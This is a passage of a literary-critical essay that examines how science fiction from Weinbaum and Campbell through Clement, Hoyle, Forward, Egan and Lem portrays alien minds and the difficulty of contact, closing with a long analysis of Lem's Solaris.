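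The wording of Campbell's challenge varies slightly between sources. The podcast StoryLink Radio quotes Asimov's version, with "a creature who thinks." SF Gateway's *On This Day* (2015) has "a creature that thinks" and gives no source. Fans quoting from memory sometimes leave out "or better than a man," which makes the task much easier. Asimov and Sturgeon both wrote for Campbell from the late 1930s, so either could have heard it from him. But they published their accounts decades later, and Sturgeon may have read Asimov's. It seems reasonable to accept that Campbell asked for something like this, but not to rely on the exact phrase.

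Asimov also linked Campbell's demand to Weinbaum, writing that Tweel "may be the first creature in science fiction to fulfil" it. But Tweel cannot have been a response to the demand, because he appeared three years before Campbell became an editor, and Weinbaum was dead by then. Weinbaum may instead have influenced Campbell. In December 1936 Campbell began publishing a series about two explorers, Penton and Blake, which the encyclopedia's *Life on Other Worlds* calls imitative of Weinbaum and much weaker. Campbell may have asked other writers for a Tweel because he had tried to write one himself. Asimov thought that if Weinbaum had lived, people might now speak of a Weinbaum revolution in science fiction instead of a Campbell one.

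### What Campbell's writers sent him

Campbell's own best-known story, "Who Goes There?", appeared in *Astounding* in August 1938 under the name Don A. Stuart. The members of an Antarctic expedition thaw out a creature they have found in the ice, and it begins to take over living things and imitate them. The men must work out which of their colleagues are still human. The creature's body is stranger than anything in Weinbaum, since it has no fixed form. But it thinks as well as a man and, when it needs to, exactly like one, and the plot depends on its passing for a person among people who know that person well.

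Van Vogt's two monsters of 1939 are also new mainly in their bodies. Coeurl, in "Black Destroyer," resembles a huge cat, and Ixtl, in "Discord in Scarlet," has four arms and four legs. Both rely on deceit more than force. SF Encyclopedia credits van Vogt with showing far more of his monsters' inner lives than earlier writers had. He could do so because their motives are easy to understand. Coeurl is hungry, and Ixtl needs living hosts for its eggs.

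During the war, writers in *Astounding* became more interested in how two species might deal with each other. Murray Leinster's "First Contact" (May 1945) is the clearest example. A human and an alien ship meet in the Crab Nebula, and neither crew dares go home in case the other follows and learns where its planet is. They are deadlocked only because both crews reason in the same way, and they escape by exchanging ships. By the end, a human officer and his alien counterpart have been passing the time with dirty jokes. The aliens have human-like minds in unfamiliar bodies, and the plot depends on that similarity.

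P. Schuyler Miller's "The Cave" (January 1943) gives its aliens different values. A man shelters from a Martian sandstorm among several native species that share a code of cooperation, and he dies because he fails to grasp it. A reader can fully understand the code even though the man does not.

Two of Campbell's authors did try to portray a mind beyond human understanding. In Heinlein's "Goldfish Bowl" (March 1942), an unknown intelligence keeps two men in a featureless room. They look for a way to prove that they are intelligent too, but fear that they have no experience in common with their captor. It may have caught them by accident and have no interest in them. Heinlein conveys how far apart two minds might be by keeping one of them hidden, so the reader learns what captivity is like for the men but almost nothing about their captor.

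Fredric Brown's "The Waveries" (January 1945) changes the substrate, the physical stuff a mind is made of. His visitors are electromagnetic waves, and stray radio broadcasts attract them to Earth. They don't seem to understand the programs and don't try to talk. People eventually conclude that they will never know whether the waveries are sentient, because the two sides share nothing that both could refer to. This is about as far from human psychology as the magazines went. But the story meets only part of Campbell's demand, because nothing shows that the waveries think as well as a man, or at all.

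Any author who takes up Campbell's challenge faces Brown's difficulty. To show that a creature thinks well, the author has to let it succeed at something readers recognize as hard, and every such success makes it seem more like us. Leinster's aliens are obviously clever because they solve a human problem in a human way. Weinbaum compromised by giving Tweel arithmetic and astronomy, which prove that he can think, and then having him dive beak first into the diagram. Critics in later decades complained about aliens who are only people underneath, and the complaint is fair for most of *Astounding*'s aliens in the 1940s.

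Campbell was partly to blame. In *The Father of Science Fiction*, Brown remembers a house style in which humans were usually cleverer and more inventive than aliens, even those with better machines. In Arthur C. Clarke's "Rescue Party" (May 1946) and van Vogt's "The Monster" (August 1948), humanity is more than a match for anyone else in space. One contributor to the Straight Dope thread recalls Asimov saying that he kept aliens out of the stories he sold Campbell because Campbell insisted that humans had something that made them better than every other race, a view Asimov connected with Campbell's racism. That is slightly overstated, because *Astounding* printed at least two Asimov stories with aliens, "Not Final!" (1941) and "Blind Alley" (1945).

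Campbell's preference for human victories does not strictly contradict his challenge, since a creature can think as well as a man and still lose. But a hero who wins by outwitting the alien has to be able to predict it, as Rosny's sage did with the Xipéhuz. "Who Goes There?" and van Vogt's monster stories depend on the same kind of problem-solving, so their aliens must be fairly easy to predict. The preference was not a rule, since Campbell also bought "Goldfish Bowl" and "The Waveries," in which no one outwits the aliens. On the whole, he got many aliens with new kinds of bodies but very few with new kinds of minds, and none of the *Astounding* stories described here has an alien that meets his challenge as fully as Tweel does.

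The words "or better than a man" were even harder to satisfy, and Campbell seems to have doubted that anyone could. The personal website entry *YouCannotWriteThatStory* repeats an anecdote in which Vernor Vinge, a younger writer, proposed a story about a human with artificially increased intelligence. Campbell told him that neither of them could write it, and added, "Nobody can!"

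## Minds made of gas, nuclear matter and patterns, 1953 to 1997

In April 1953 *Astounding*, still edited by Campbell, began to serialize *Mission of Gravity* by Hal Clement, the pen name of Harry Stubbs, a science teacher. Clement wrote what people later called hard science fiction, which tries to stay within known science. He chose the physical conditions first, calculated what followed from them, and designed creatures that could live there. He thought of this as a game in which readers hunted for his mistakes, and he published an article alongside the serial explaining how he had worked everything out.

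Clement based the planet Mesklin on a 1943 report by the astronomer Kaj Strand, who inferred from the motions of the double star 61 Cygni that it had an unseen companion about sixteen times as massive as Jupiter. The companion probably doesn't exist. Gravity on such a planet would be about three hundred times as strong as on Earth, and Clement wanted a human to be able to land there, so he made Mesklin spin once every eighteen minutes. The spin flattens the planet and cancels most of the gravity at the equator, where a visitor weighs only three times as much as at home. At the poles the visitor would weigh 665 times as much, although Clement later redid the calculation on a computer and got about 275. Mesklin is far too cold for liquid water, so Clement and Isaac Asimov, who taught biochemistry, filled its seas with methane.

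The Mesklinites look like centipedes, forty centimeters long and close to the ground. By Clement's original figure, a fall of fifteen centimeters at the pole would hit as hard as a fall of a hundred meters on Earth. They dread heights and having anything above them, and they have no concept of throwing. Early in the novel, the human explorer Charles Lackland puts Barlennan, a Mesklinite sea captain, on the roof of a tank. Barlennan is terrified, but his fear seems to be a habit he brought from home. Lackland can survive only near the equator, where gravity is much weaker, and a body built for hundreds of times Earth's gravity would probably have taken a fall there quite well. The science fiction podcaster Andy Johnson instead explains the terror by saying that a fall could have killed Barlennan.

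Physics gives the Mesklinites some unusual fears and leaves them without at least one concept. Otherwise Barlennan is a shrewd merchant who works out what his human partners need and how much he can charge for it. Black Gate's *Mission of Gravity by Hal Clement* suggests that Clement made his aliens think like people because the reader sees Mesklin through their eyes, but expresses a wish that they were a little stranger. Clement also passed over a likely effect of Mesklin's cold, which would greatly slow most chemical reactions. A brain at −170 °C might well think very slowly, yet Barlennan chats with Lackland at normal speed.

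### A brain the size of an orbit

The alien in Fred Hoyle's *The Black Cloud* (1957) has no solid body. Hoyle, a Cambridge astronomer, said in 1971 that he had written the novel to explore ideas that science could not yet investigate, according to *Fred Hoyle*, an online exhibition by St John's College, Cambridge.

In Fred Hoyle's *The Black Cloud* (1957), a dark cloud drifts into the solar system, stops around the sun and blocks its light, and a quarter of the world's population dies. Scientists in an English manor house, led by the astronomer Chris Kingsley, notice that their radio messages keep fading out. Whichever frequency they use, the upper atmosphere becomes electrically charged just enough to block it. They repeat the trial, get the same result, and conclude that the Cloud is alive.

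Like Stapledon's living stars, the Cloud has a body made mostly of gas. Darling's encyclopedia entry *The Black Cloud* describes its brain as complex networks of molecules, which the Cloud can enlarge and specialize at will. These networks store what it knows, and radio waves serve as its nerves. The scientists wonder whether the Cloud contains one creature or many. If there are many, radio would link them so closely that they would in effect be telepathic, and the distinction would hardly matter.

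The Cloud learns English from the material the scientists send, and a machine reads out its messages in the voice of Joe, the manor's gardener. It is surprised to hear from a planet, because it regards planets as "extreme outposts of life." It says that gravity limits how large an animal can grow on a solid surface, and that animals there need so much muscle for moving and bone for protection that they have little weight to spare for brain. It adds that planets are short of food, because living things build their food with starlight and a planet catches very little of it. The Cloud is making basic chemicals about ten billion times as fast as the whole surface of the Earth.

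That figure is reasonable. The Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the sun's light, and plants turn roughly a thousandth of that into food, so a creature wrapped around the sun could easily do ten billion times better. The Cloud also says that where food is scarce, animals fight over it, and strength beats the beginnings of intelligence. It thinks humans owe their intelligence largely to grass. Grass appeared about fifty million years ago, and because animals can crop it down to the ground, it upset the existing order enough for intelligence to establish itself.

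Hoyle makes humans the improbable ones by having the Cloud explain why intelligence should be rare on planets, but the Cloud doesn't explain why a creature with plenty of food and no obvious enemies would become intelligent. Darling raises a related objection that particles in the thin gas between the stars meet so seldom that life there might need far longer than the age of the universe to evolve. Hoyle's answer was the steady-state universe he believed in, which has no beginning and so gives evolution unlimited time. When the scientists ask the Cloud about the first of its kind, it doubts that there was one. But the evidence later went against the steady-state theory, on which Hoyle's answer depends.

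The humans and the Cloud have science and mathematics in common. Kingsley thinks this is because the universe produced both of them, and he defines intelligent life as something that "reflects the basic structure of the Universe." The Cloud has more trouble with music, and after asking about love and sex it deduces that humans must have a population problem. Its motives are easy to follow. When the Americans and the Soviets fire hydrogen bombs at it, the scientists warn it, and it sends the rockets back. It then announces that it is leaving, because a neighbor two light-years away has claimed to have solved certain deep problems and then fallen silent. The same thing has happened twice before in two billion years. Like a human scientist, the Cloud wants to know why the laws of physics are what they are, and whether some larger intelligence chose them.

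### The lessons that killed Weichart and Kingsley

Before the Cloud leaves, the scientists ask whether it can tell them what it knows about such questions. It says they would first have to learn its language, and designs a way to teach them through a rack of electronic screens. A scientist named Weichart volunteers. He sits in front of the screens for hours, apparently in a trance, until his temperature rises and he dies.

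Kingsley tries the next day and asks the Cloud to send everything more slowly. He lasts longer than Weichart but also dies. In a lucid moment before his death, he explains that the difficulty is reconciling the new knowledge with what he already believes, as if someone had tried to put modern science into the head of an ancient Greek. He adds that a simpler mind, such as Joe the gardener's, might have managed better.

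Black Gate's *A Scientist's Science Fiction Novel* finds in these deaths a hint that the structure of the human mind may put some truths beyond it, but notes that the Cloud, which says genius is learned, may not agree. Kingsley's diagnosis is closer to the Cloud's view, since he blames what he had already learned rather than the kind of brain he has. The slower pace also seems to have helped him, which would be odd if no human could grasp the ideas. Humans might therefore be able, in principle, to understand the Cloud's thinking with enough time, memory and tools.

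The Cloud and the scientists discussed grass, Beethoven and the origin of life, and they understood each other well enough while the Cloud did the translating. The disaster came later, when two people tried to think in the Cloud's language. *Communicating with The Other*, a forum post that compares the novel with Lem's *Solaris*, overstates the problem when it concludes that real two-way communication with the Cloud was impossible.

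### The cheela

In *The Emergence of Intelligence in the Universe*, Hoyle mentions the possibility of life made of nuclear matter, the tightly packed material of atomic nuclei, but calls it "more a matter for a science fiction story." Robert L. Forward wrote such a story, *Dragon's Egg* (1980), though he credited the idea to the astronomer Frank Drake. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Forward, Robert L* describes Forward as a senior scientist at Hughes Research Laboratories and one of the most devoted hard science fiction writers of the 1980s.

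The novel is set on a neutron star, a collapsed dead star with half the sun's mass in a ball twenty kilometers wide. Gravity at its surface is 67 billion times Earth's. In ordinary molecules, electrons hold the atoms together. In the star's crust, the nuclei are so close that the strong nuclear force, which holds each nucleus together, can also bind them to one another. Forward imagines living things made of complex "molecules" of bare nuclei.

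The most intelligent of these are the cheela. Forward gave them about as many nuclei as humans to make them about as complex, so a cheela weighs about seventy kilograms. Its body is a flat disc five millimeters across and half a millimeter high. (The article by Forward that Darling quotes in *Dragon's Egg* gives a width of fifty millimeters, which must be a slip. At the density he gives, seventy kilograms fills a hundredth of a cubic centimeter, which is the volume of the smaller disc.) A cheela's eyes are so tiny that they see clearly only in ultraviolet light and the longest X-rays. It talks by strumming the crust with its underside.

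Nuclear reactions are also much faster than chemical ones, so the cheela live and think about a million times faster than people. A typical lifetime is forty minutes. Most of the novel takes place in a single month of 2050, in which the cheela go from inventing agriculture to traveling in space while a human crew watches from orbit. They take the human ship for a god and build an arena for its worshippers. The arena is so regular that the humans realize someone intelligent must live there, and they send down simple pictures by laser. The first successful reply comes seventy minutes later, which is about 130 years for the cheela. To send it, a cheela engineer has to climb a mountain range and get directly under the ship, although her species is terrified of heights.

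Humans speak too slowly for the cheela to converse with them. In Forward's example, a cheela would hear the first half of "hello" on Sunday and the second half on the following Saturday. The humans instead send sections of their library, which the cheela read. Within a day of the first human message, the cheela are far ahead of the humans. They decide that handing over their technology would stunt human development, so they leave clues in places that are hard to reach.

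The cheela live so much faster than the humans that they become more powerful within hours, but they are hardly any harder to understand. They develop farming, organized religion, writing and astronomy in much the same order as humans did. During a famine, the old sacrifice themselves to save the clan. The two species have to exchange documents instead of talking, but they have little trouble understanding each other.

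### How long a thought takes

A thought belongs to one mind only if the parts of that mind can affect one another during the thought. The thought must therefore last at least as long as a signal takes to cross the mind, and it normally lasts much longer because the parts have to exchange many signals. A signal crosses a human head in about a thousandth of a second, so a half-second thought leaves time for about five hundred crossings.

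*Communicating with The Other* says that the Cloud is about as wide as the distance from the Earth to the sun, and Darling says that it is as big as the orbit of Venus. Light takes a little over eight minutes to cross the first distance and twelve to cross the second. Radio waves travel at the speed of light and nothing travels faster, so the Cloud's signals cannot cross it any sooner. Five hundred crossings would take between three and four days, so Kingsley should have to wait that long for a quick reply if the whole Cloud thinks about each question as thoroughly as a person does in half a second.

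The Cloud is about half a billion years old, but a signal takes at least half a million times as long to cross it as to cross a human head. Measured in crossings, its life so far is equivalent to between seven hundred and a thousand years of human thought.

Stapledon let his nebulae think slowly, but in Hoyle's novel the Cloud converses fairly easily, and when the scientists play it Beethoven's *Hammerklavier* sonata, it asks them to speed the music up. Hoyle could defend this speed by having a small part of the Cloud do the talking. Light travels three hundred kilometers in a thousandth of a second, so a pocket of gas that wide could exchange signals as quickly as a human brain. The gas is very thin, perhaps a millionth as dense as air. But if the Cloud has the mass of Jupiter, as Darling says, spread evenly through a ball, the pocket would still contain between five and fifteen million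 tons of gas, billions of times the mass of a human brain. That seems enough to hold a conversation. The pocket could not consult the rest of the Cloud in time to answer, however, so Kingsley would be talking to a small part of the Cloud that answers on its own.

A cheela, by contrast, has the advantage of being small. Light crosses its five-millimeter body in about seventeen trillionths of a second. To think a million times faster than a person, a cheela needs signals that cross its body in a billionth of a second. That requires a speed of five thousand kilometers per second, less than two percent of the speed of light, so Forward's figure is well within what physics allows. The small body accounts for only a factor of about thirty, and faster signals have to account for the rest. At that rate, a typical cheela's forty-minute life is equivalent to about 76 human years.

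### Creatures in a carpet

The Australian writer Greg Egan separated the mind from its material even further in "Wang's Carpets" (1995), which he later worked into his novel *Diaspora* (1997). His explorers, descendants of humanity who live as software, have sent copies of their whole community to other stars. On Orpheus, a planet orbiting Vega, they find an ocean full of floating carpets. Each carpet is one enormous molecule, a flat sheet of sugar units that grows at its edges. When the water tears a carpet apart, the pieces keep growing. The carpets are alive but appear to have little or no intelligence.

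The title refers to the mathematician Hao Wang, who studied a kind of tiling puzzle in 1961. A Wang tile is a square with a color on each edge. The puzzle is to cover an infinite floor with unlimited copies of a few kinds of tile, matching colors where tiles touch and never rotating a tile. Wang conjectured that any set of tiles that can cover the floor can do so in a repeating pattern. If that were true, a computer could always determine whether a given set works.

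Wang was wrong, because tiles can calculate. In one set of tiles, the bottom edge represents a binary digit, the right edge a 0 or 1 to add to it, the top edge the resulting digit, and the left edge the carry. There are four combinations of digit and number to add, so four kinds of tile are enough. When a row of tiles is laid above a row of digits, with a 1 coming in at the right-hand end, the top edges show the next number up. Each further row adds one more. The rows therefore count in binary, although laying them only requires finding the tile that fits each place.

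With enough kinds of tile, each row can record the complete state of a computer and the next row its state one step later, so a set of tiles can carry out any calculation that a computer can. Wang's student Robert Berger used this to prove that no general method can tell whether a given set of tiles will cover the floor. He also found a set of 20,426 kinds of tile that covers it without ever repeating.

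In Egan's story the sugar units of the carpets act as Wang tiles. A new unit attaches only where its shape fits its neighbors, so a growing carpet carries out a calculation. The result looks random until an explorer named Karpal applies a Fourier transform, which describes a pattern as a mixture of waves. He treats the strength of each wave as a position along its own axis, which gives a space of about a thousand dimensions. The contents of this space change from one row of tiles to the next. When Karpal displays a sixteen-dimensional slice of it, he sees swimming animals, which the explorers call squid. He believes they are conscious, because they seem to carry models of themselves and of one another.

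The carpet grows because sugar units fit together, and it would grow just as well if the pattern meant nothing. The squid cannot sense the ocean, the carpet or Vega. Their time passes only as new rows form, so they would not notice if the growth stopped for a thousand years and then resumed. The explorers crossed space partly to show other software communities that the physical universe was worth more attention than their artificial worlds, and they are embarrassed that the first minds they find also live in an artificial world.

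The squid are a purer example of minds made of patterns than the Cloud or the cheela, because in principle they could move to another machine. Any machine that carried out the same calculation would contain the same squid, with the same thoughts. The carpet determines only how fast they live, as measured by outside clocks. This assumes that a mind is a pattern and that any material able to hold the pattern can support the mind. Many philosophers doubt this, but Egan's explorers can hardly do so, since they are patterns themselves.

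### What physics leaves open

In these stories, a mind's speed, senses and size depend heavily on its substrate, but its goals depend on it only slightly. The Cloud has to feed on starlight and the cheela have to eat, so both will look for food and avoid being destroyed. But thin gas doesn't explain the Cloud's curiosity about the origin of physical law, nor does nuclear matter explain the cheela's religion. Hoyle could have given the same body and intelligence to a Cloud that cared only about arranging its dust in perfect rings, without changing his physics.

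It is harder to judge whether these minds would share our concepts. The Mesklinites' surroundings leave them without an idea as basic as throwing, and it is hard to imagine what the squid would make of three dimensions. But Kingsley's argument suggests that creatures might arrive at the same logic and physics because they all have to cope with the same universe. Egan and others later defended more careful arguments that any general intelligence can understand any other. Even if Kingsley is right, creatures that share our physics may not share our idea of property or of a person.

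Clement, Hoyle and Forward mostly filled these gaps with familiar kinds of people. Their aliens are traders, scholars and pioneers, and the Cloud shares its author's opinion of the Big Bang. Egan avoids the problem mostly by saying little about what squid want. There is a practical reason for not inventing unfamiliar desires. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction observes that writers of this kind struggle to fit so much information into a suspenseful story. Forward's later novel *The Flight of the Dragonfly* (1984) lost much of its science before publication, and the new edition that restored it needed appendices of graphs and diagrams. A reader who is already learning nuclear physics and a new anatomy may have little patience left for unfamiliar desires as well.

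## Lem on contact that fails, 1959 to 1986

Clement, Hoyle and Forward gave their aliens familiar motives. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem (1921–2006) usually left his aliens' motives unexplained and wrote about the people trying to discover them. Lem had studied medicine and then the history and methods of science, and whole chapters of his best-known novel are about an imaginary branch of research.

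Rieger (2022), in *The “alien” alien in Stanislaw Lem’s Solaris*, points out that failed communication is already central to Lem's first novel, *The Man from Mars* (1946). In *The Astronauts* (1951), though, explorers on Venus work out that its inhabitants destroyed themselves in a nuclear war. The scientists in *Solaris* (1961) never learn anything so definite, and after about a century of research they still disagree over whether the planet's only inhabitant is a thinking being.

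Contact, as used here, requires each side to understand something of the other. Tembo (2024), in *The Fathomless Ocean of Objectivity*, observes that science fiction often equates contact with meeting. In *Solaris*, the two sides met long before the story starts but still have not made contact.

The narrator is Kris Kelvin, a psychologist who joins a nearly deserted research station above the planet's ocean. The first English edition, Lem's *Solaris* (1970), is a translation of a French translation. It renames Kelvin's dead wife Harey as Rheya and his colleague Snaut as Snow.

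### An ocean that steadies its planet

Solaris circles two suns, one red and one blue. Astronomers in the novel ignore it at first, because they believe that no planet of a double star can support life. The combined pull of the two suns should keep changing the shape of the orbit, so that the planet alternately bakes and freezes. By their calculations, Solaris will be half the Earth's distance from the sun closer to the red star within half a million years, and will fall into it a million years after that. (Real planets of double stars can have stable orbits, and astronomers have since found a number of them.)

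Then new measurements show that the orbit is not changing. Some astronomers try to discredit their colleagues or their colleagues' computers. Expeditions find that a jelly-like ocean covers almost the whole planet and that local gravity varies with its activity. The ocean seems to be correcting the orbit itself, without machines. Humans in the novel can also make artificial gravity, but only with complicated nuclear reactions and enormous heat.

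The scientists disagree at once. The biologists study the jelly and decide that the ocean is primitive, a single monstrous cell. The physicists study the planet's orbit and decide that the ocean is a structure perhaps more complex than any living thing on Earth. A third group calls it an extremely rare geological formation. Each group reasons sensibly from the evidence it knows best, and the biologists are the least inclined to credit the ocean with anything like a mind.

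Darko Suvin, a critic who wrote the afterword to the 1970 edition, thinks the ocean is undoubtedly intelligent by Lem's own standard. In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a long book on the future of technology, Lem defined intelligence roughly as the ability to counteract disturbances in one's surroundings using knowledge from the past. The ocean's stabilizing of the planet's orbit isn't enough to meet this definition, since a thermostat also counteracts disturbances. But the ocean does seem to learn in a simple way. It reshaped the instruments that the first explorers lowered into it, and after two years it stopped doing so. When Kelvin holds out his hand on the shore, a wave closes around it, leaving a thin layer of air next to his glove. After he repeats this several times, a wave avoids him.

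### Structures with no known use

The ocean also builds things. Extensors, the most common of its large structures, are moving ridges, miles long, that would dwarf the Grand Canyon. Giese, the planet's great cataloguer, prided himself on avoiding speculation, yet he first named extensors "tides" after something he knew from Earth.

A mimoid copies anything solid within eight or nine miles, from a passing cloud to an aircraft, and usually makes the copy much larger. It will copy a doll or a carving of a dog, but it ignores people and living plants. Some days it hardly moves. The planet's early researchers, who call themselves solarists, hoped to establish contact through the mimoids because copying looks like a reply. They eventually had to admit that the process involves nothing more than copying.

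A symmetriad begins as a shining ball that swells out of the ocean, bursts at the top and folds inward. Pillars, vaults and galleries grow inside it at great speed until the structure has two halves that mirror each other in the smallest detail. Even a small one is half a mile high. Light may bend differently inside it, or gravity may pulse. Two or three hours later, waves batter it and it collapses. No two are alike. A solarist named Fremont proposed that the ocean used symmetriads as computers to work out problems, but too many observations contradicted him. Another, Averian, compared a symmetriad to a building made of living material that starts out Babylonian and grows through Greek, Roman, Gothic and Baroque forms. Kelvin finds this comparison attractive but evasive, because it helps people imagine a symmetriad only by replacing it with something from Earth.

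Kelvin remembers showing schoolchildren around an institute that held more than ninety thousand film reels of symmetriads. A girl of about fifteen asked, "And what is it for?" Neither he nor the other guides could answer her.

### A century of rival schools

Solaristics, the study of the planet Solaris, has its own journals, prizes and heresies. Its first theory was that the ocean was a lifeless chemical mass that mechanically kept the planet in its orbit. This became hard to defend once explorers noticed that the jelly-like ocean drew back at the speed of sound to let them through. By the time Kelvin was a student, almost everyone agreed that it was alive.

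Mathematicians then analyzed the ocean's electrical discharges and found patterns resembling those that physicists use to describe matter and energy. They concluded that the ocean was a planet-sized brain thinking about the nature of the universe, and that their instruments had picked up scraps of an endless monologue. But no experiment ever produced the same reaction twice, so they could not test an interpretation of one scrap against another. The resemblance to physics was also weak evidence of thought, because things that don't think, such as waterfalls, also obey equations.

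In *Solaris*, newspapers preferred the idea that the ocean was a cosmic sage that had long ago understood that all action is futile. This was wrong, because the ocean is constantly active. A later generation of scientists decided that the ocean was degenerating, and that the extensors and mimoids it formed were tumors or death throes. Kelvin compares these scientists to rejected suitors taking revenge. They also had nothing to base the diagnosis on, since a doctor recognizes a tumor by knowing what healthy tissue looks like, and nobody had ever seen a healthy ocean of this kind. Other researchers classified the tallest structures as limbs or sense organs, which Kelvin compares to calling earthquakes the Earth's gymnastics.

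One administrator argued that the ocean had not noticed people, as an elephant does not notice ants on its back, and wanted gigantic machines to attract its attention. Others hoped to keep a piece of it alive in a laboratory, but every sample rotted to a light metallic ash. Kelvin compared recordings of human grief, despair and pleasure with the ocean's discharges in his doctoral thesis, and found similarities he thought worth following up. One newspaper reported his findings under the headline "The Despairing Jelly."

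Two outsiders attacked solaristics as a whole. Grattenstrom, a self-taught physicist, argued that even the most abstract physics reflects the human body and its senses, so contact between people and any nonhuman civilization is impossible. Muntius called solaristics a religion disguised as a science, with prophets, schisms, and believers who waited for contact as others wait for the Second Coming. Gibarian, one of the station's scientists, replied that Muntius had left out all the work based on solid evidence about a real planet. Kelvin agrees with Gibarian, and the novel's events partly support them. When the ocean finally does something that involves people directly, Kelvin goes back to the library and strikes out every theory that described it as a hermit unaware of the outside world. Solaricists never narrow the remaining theories to one.

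### The visitors

Shortly before Kelvin arrives, the crew bombards the ocean with powerful X-rays, in breach of an international ban. Eight or nine days later, the crew members begin to find visitors with them when they wake. Each visitor is a living copy of a person connected with something the crew member is ashamed of. Kelvin's is Harey, who killed herself ten years earlier with drugs he had left in a drawer after a quarrel. She looks and talks as he remembers her, but her dress has no fastenings, and he has to cut it off her. She cannot bear to be away from him and does not know where she came from. Kelvin tricks her into a rocket and launches it. Another Harey soon appears, with no memory of what happened to the first.

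The crew learns that the copies are made of neutrinos, heal almost at once, and first appear while their hosts are asleep. It cannot discover what the copies are for. Kelvin and Snaut offer three explanations, all of which fit the facts. Kelvin calls the affair "psychic vivisection," an experiment performed on people without their consent. Snaut replies that the ocean may have found their most deeply buried wishes and sent them presents. He also suggests that it was answering one kind of radiation with another.

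Snaut then imagines the reverse case, in which he knows exactly how to make a symmetriad and drops one into the ocean. He would still have no idea what it meant to the ocean. The ocean may be in the same position with Harey. It may have perfectly copied the most sharply defined record in Kelvin's brain without knowing that the record was of a woman he had loved and failed. If so, its skill in copying human bodies is no evidence that it understands human beings.

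In another scene, which may be a dream, Kelvin hears the dead Gibarian say, "Where there are no men, there cannot be motives accessible to men." Snaut had earlier put some of the blame on the explorers. "We have no need of other worlds. We need mirrors," he said, complaining that people claim to want other worlds when they only want to extend their own.

The crew tries once more, with an X-ray beam that carries a recording of Kelvin's waking brain activity. About two weeks later the ocean throws up immense wings of foam. Harey asks Snaut to destroy her with a device that breaks up neutrino structures, and this time she does not come back. Snaut connects her failure to return with the foam. If he is right, the ocean has answered a human message, but nobody can say how it understood that message.

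### The argument of *Solaris*

The solarists have more data than their libraries can hold, but every interpretation of it takes its central idea from human life, such as a tide, a computer, a disease, a punishment or a gift. To choose between two interpretations, such as a gift and an experiment, they would have to know what the ocean was trying to do. But they can judge its purposes only from the behavior they are trying to interpret, and the ocean may have no purpose that human words could describe.

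The point about human categories is weaker than it sounds. "Orbit" and "neutrino" are human ideas too, and they work well on Solaris. The crew uses ordinary physics to build the device that destroys Harey, so what the ocean makes obeys laws that people have discovered. Grattenstrom's pamphlet has the same weakness. It may show that our physics began with our senses, but ideas that began that way can still be true. Rieger compares him to Kurt Gödel, the logician who proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. The comparison is too generous, because Grattenstrom offers only a list of resemblances instead of a proof.

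The argument is much stronger for purposes. People can discover what an animal is after without sharing a language with it, mostly by repetition. For example, they block one route to the food and see whether the rat finds another. Rosny's sage learned the habits of the Xipéhuz in much the same way. This method fails on Solaris because the ocean hardly ever does the same thing twice. The one exception is that it keeps its orbit steady year after year, from which the solarists can infer that it "wants" to stay out of the red sun. But staying out of the sun would help it pursue almost any goal, so they learn very little from this about what else it might want.

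Lem therefore makes a strong case that the ocean would be hard to understand, but he gives no argument that it would be impossible. The solarists might have understood it if it had repeated itself more, or if they had had a few thousand more years of patient work.

### What Lem said he meant

According to *Unspeakable Otherness* (Doubinsky, 2022), Lem refused to interpret his own books and left that to the reader, though he sometimes made exceptions. He told one interviewer that the idea behind Harey's returns could be derived from Kant's thing-in-itself, which is reality apart from how our minds present it. In 1989 he said that the ocean appears to be doing something rational whose meaning humans cannot grasp (quoted in Glenn, 2024, *SEMIOPUNK (11)*).

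His fullest statement, *Lem at Amazon*, on Lem.pl, dates from December 2002, just after Steven Soderbergh's film version came out. Lem wrote that one should not call the ocean either thinking or non-thinking, though it was certainly active and did some things voluntarily. Scientists could describe its structures with mathematical precision but could not understand them. He had wanted to show people meeting something that exists, perhaps mightily, but "cannot be reduced to human concepts, ideas or images." He added that this was why he had called the book *Solaris* and not *Love in Outer Space*.

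The same statement shows how hard this is. Within a few paragraphs, Lem calls the ocean stubborn and refers to the workings of its ego. He might have defended these as figures of speech, but his solarists could say the same about their use of "tides" and "tumors."

Lem also went further than the novel does. In one of his last e-mails to the scholar Peter Swirski, quoted in Lin's *Solaris* (2025), he declared that meaningful contact with extraterrestrial intelligence is "simply not possible" because evolution can take an almost unlimited variety of paths. Variety alone does not establish this, since bats and dolphins took very different paths and both evolved echolocation. Lem would have to show that evolution also produces an unlimited variety of minds, and the novel offers little support for that because its ocean has no known ancestors, relatives or rivals.

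### Is the ocean really alien?

Critics disagree about whether the novel is about something nonhuman. Lin reads the planet as a metaphor for the human brain. Both have hemispheres, ripples and a gluey texture. Lin admits that this likeness is too obvious and that the ocean is supposed to have no nervous system, so the argument depends more on a comparison with a black box, a device whose inputs and outputs we can see but whose workings we cannot. People know their own brains in roughly that way. On this reading, the strangeness Kelvin encounters would be his own. The visitors resemble figures in a dream, whose words the dreamer's brain produces even though the dreamer doesn't know what they will say next.

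Slawkowska-Rode and Slawkowski-Rode (2021), in *Revisiting Solaris*, take the ocean to be something truly other. They argue that Lem not only calls it unknowable but also tries to show that even its unknowability cannot be put into words. As evidence they cite descriptions that Kelvin contradicts or withdraws. He says that about three hundred forms occur fairly regularly, but also that the ocean rarely repeats itself. He says that a mimoid looks like a city from above, then dismisses the likeness as an illusion. In their view, people do encounter the ocean, but through fear and other bodily feelings, which come before any theory.

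Lin's reading works best for the visitors, who come from the crew's minds. It explains much less about the century before they appeared, when the ocean was steadying an orbit and building symmetriads without drawing on human memories. The rival reading covers both and is closer to what Lem said he intended. But dread is poor evidence of contact, because people also feel it in thunderstorms and on high bridges, where it reflects more about them than about their surroundings.

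Balcerzan's reading in *Seeking Only Man* (1975) is closer to Lin's. He considers Snaut's complaint that explorers are only looking for Man the key sentence of *Solaris*, and thinks the novel is really about what we owe to the people who live on in our memories. He also reports that Lem wrote on the flyleaf of the first edition of *His Master's Voice* that he did not completely understand *Solaris* himself.

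### Ignorance or impossibility

One objection to using *Solaris* as evidence about alien minds is that Lem invented the ocean and then refused to explain it. The solarists fail because he decided that they would. A novel cannot show that such a being could exist, and this one does not refute the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's later argument that we could understand intelligent aliens because they would face the same basic constraints as we do.

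The objection is correct, but it overlooks how well the novel shows researchers working on a question that may be unanswerable. The solarists do not know whether they are a hundred years from an answer or whether there is no answer they could grasp. In either case their archives would keep growing without agreement, so they have no good reason to stop or to continue.

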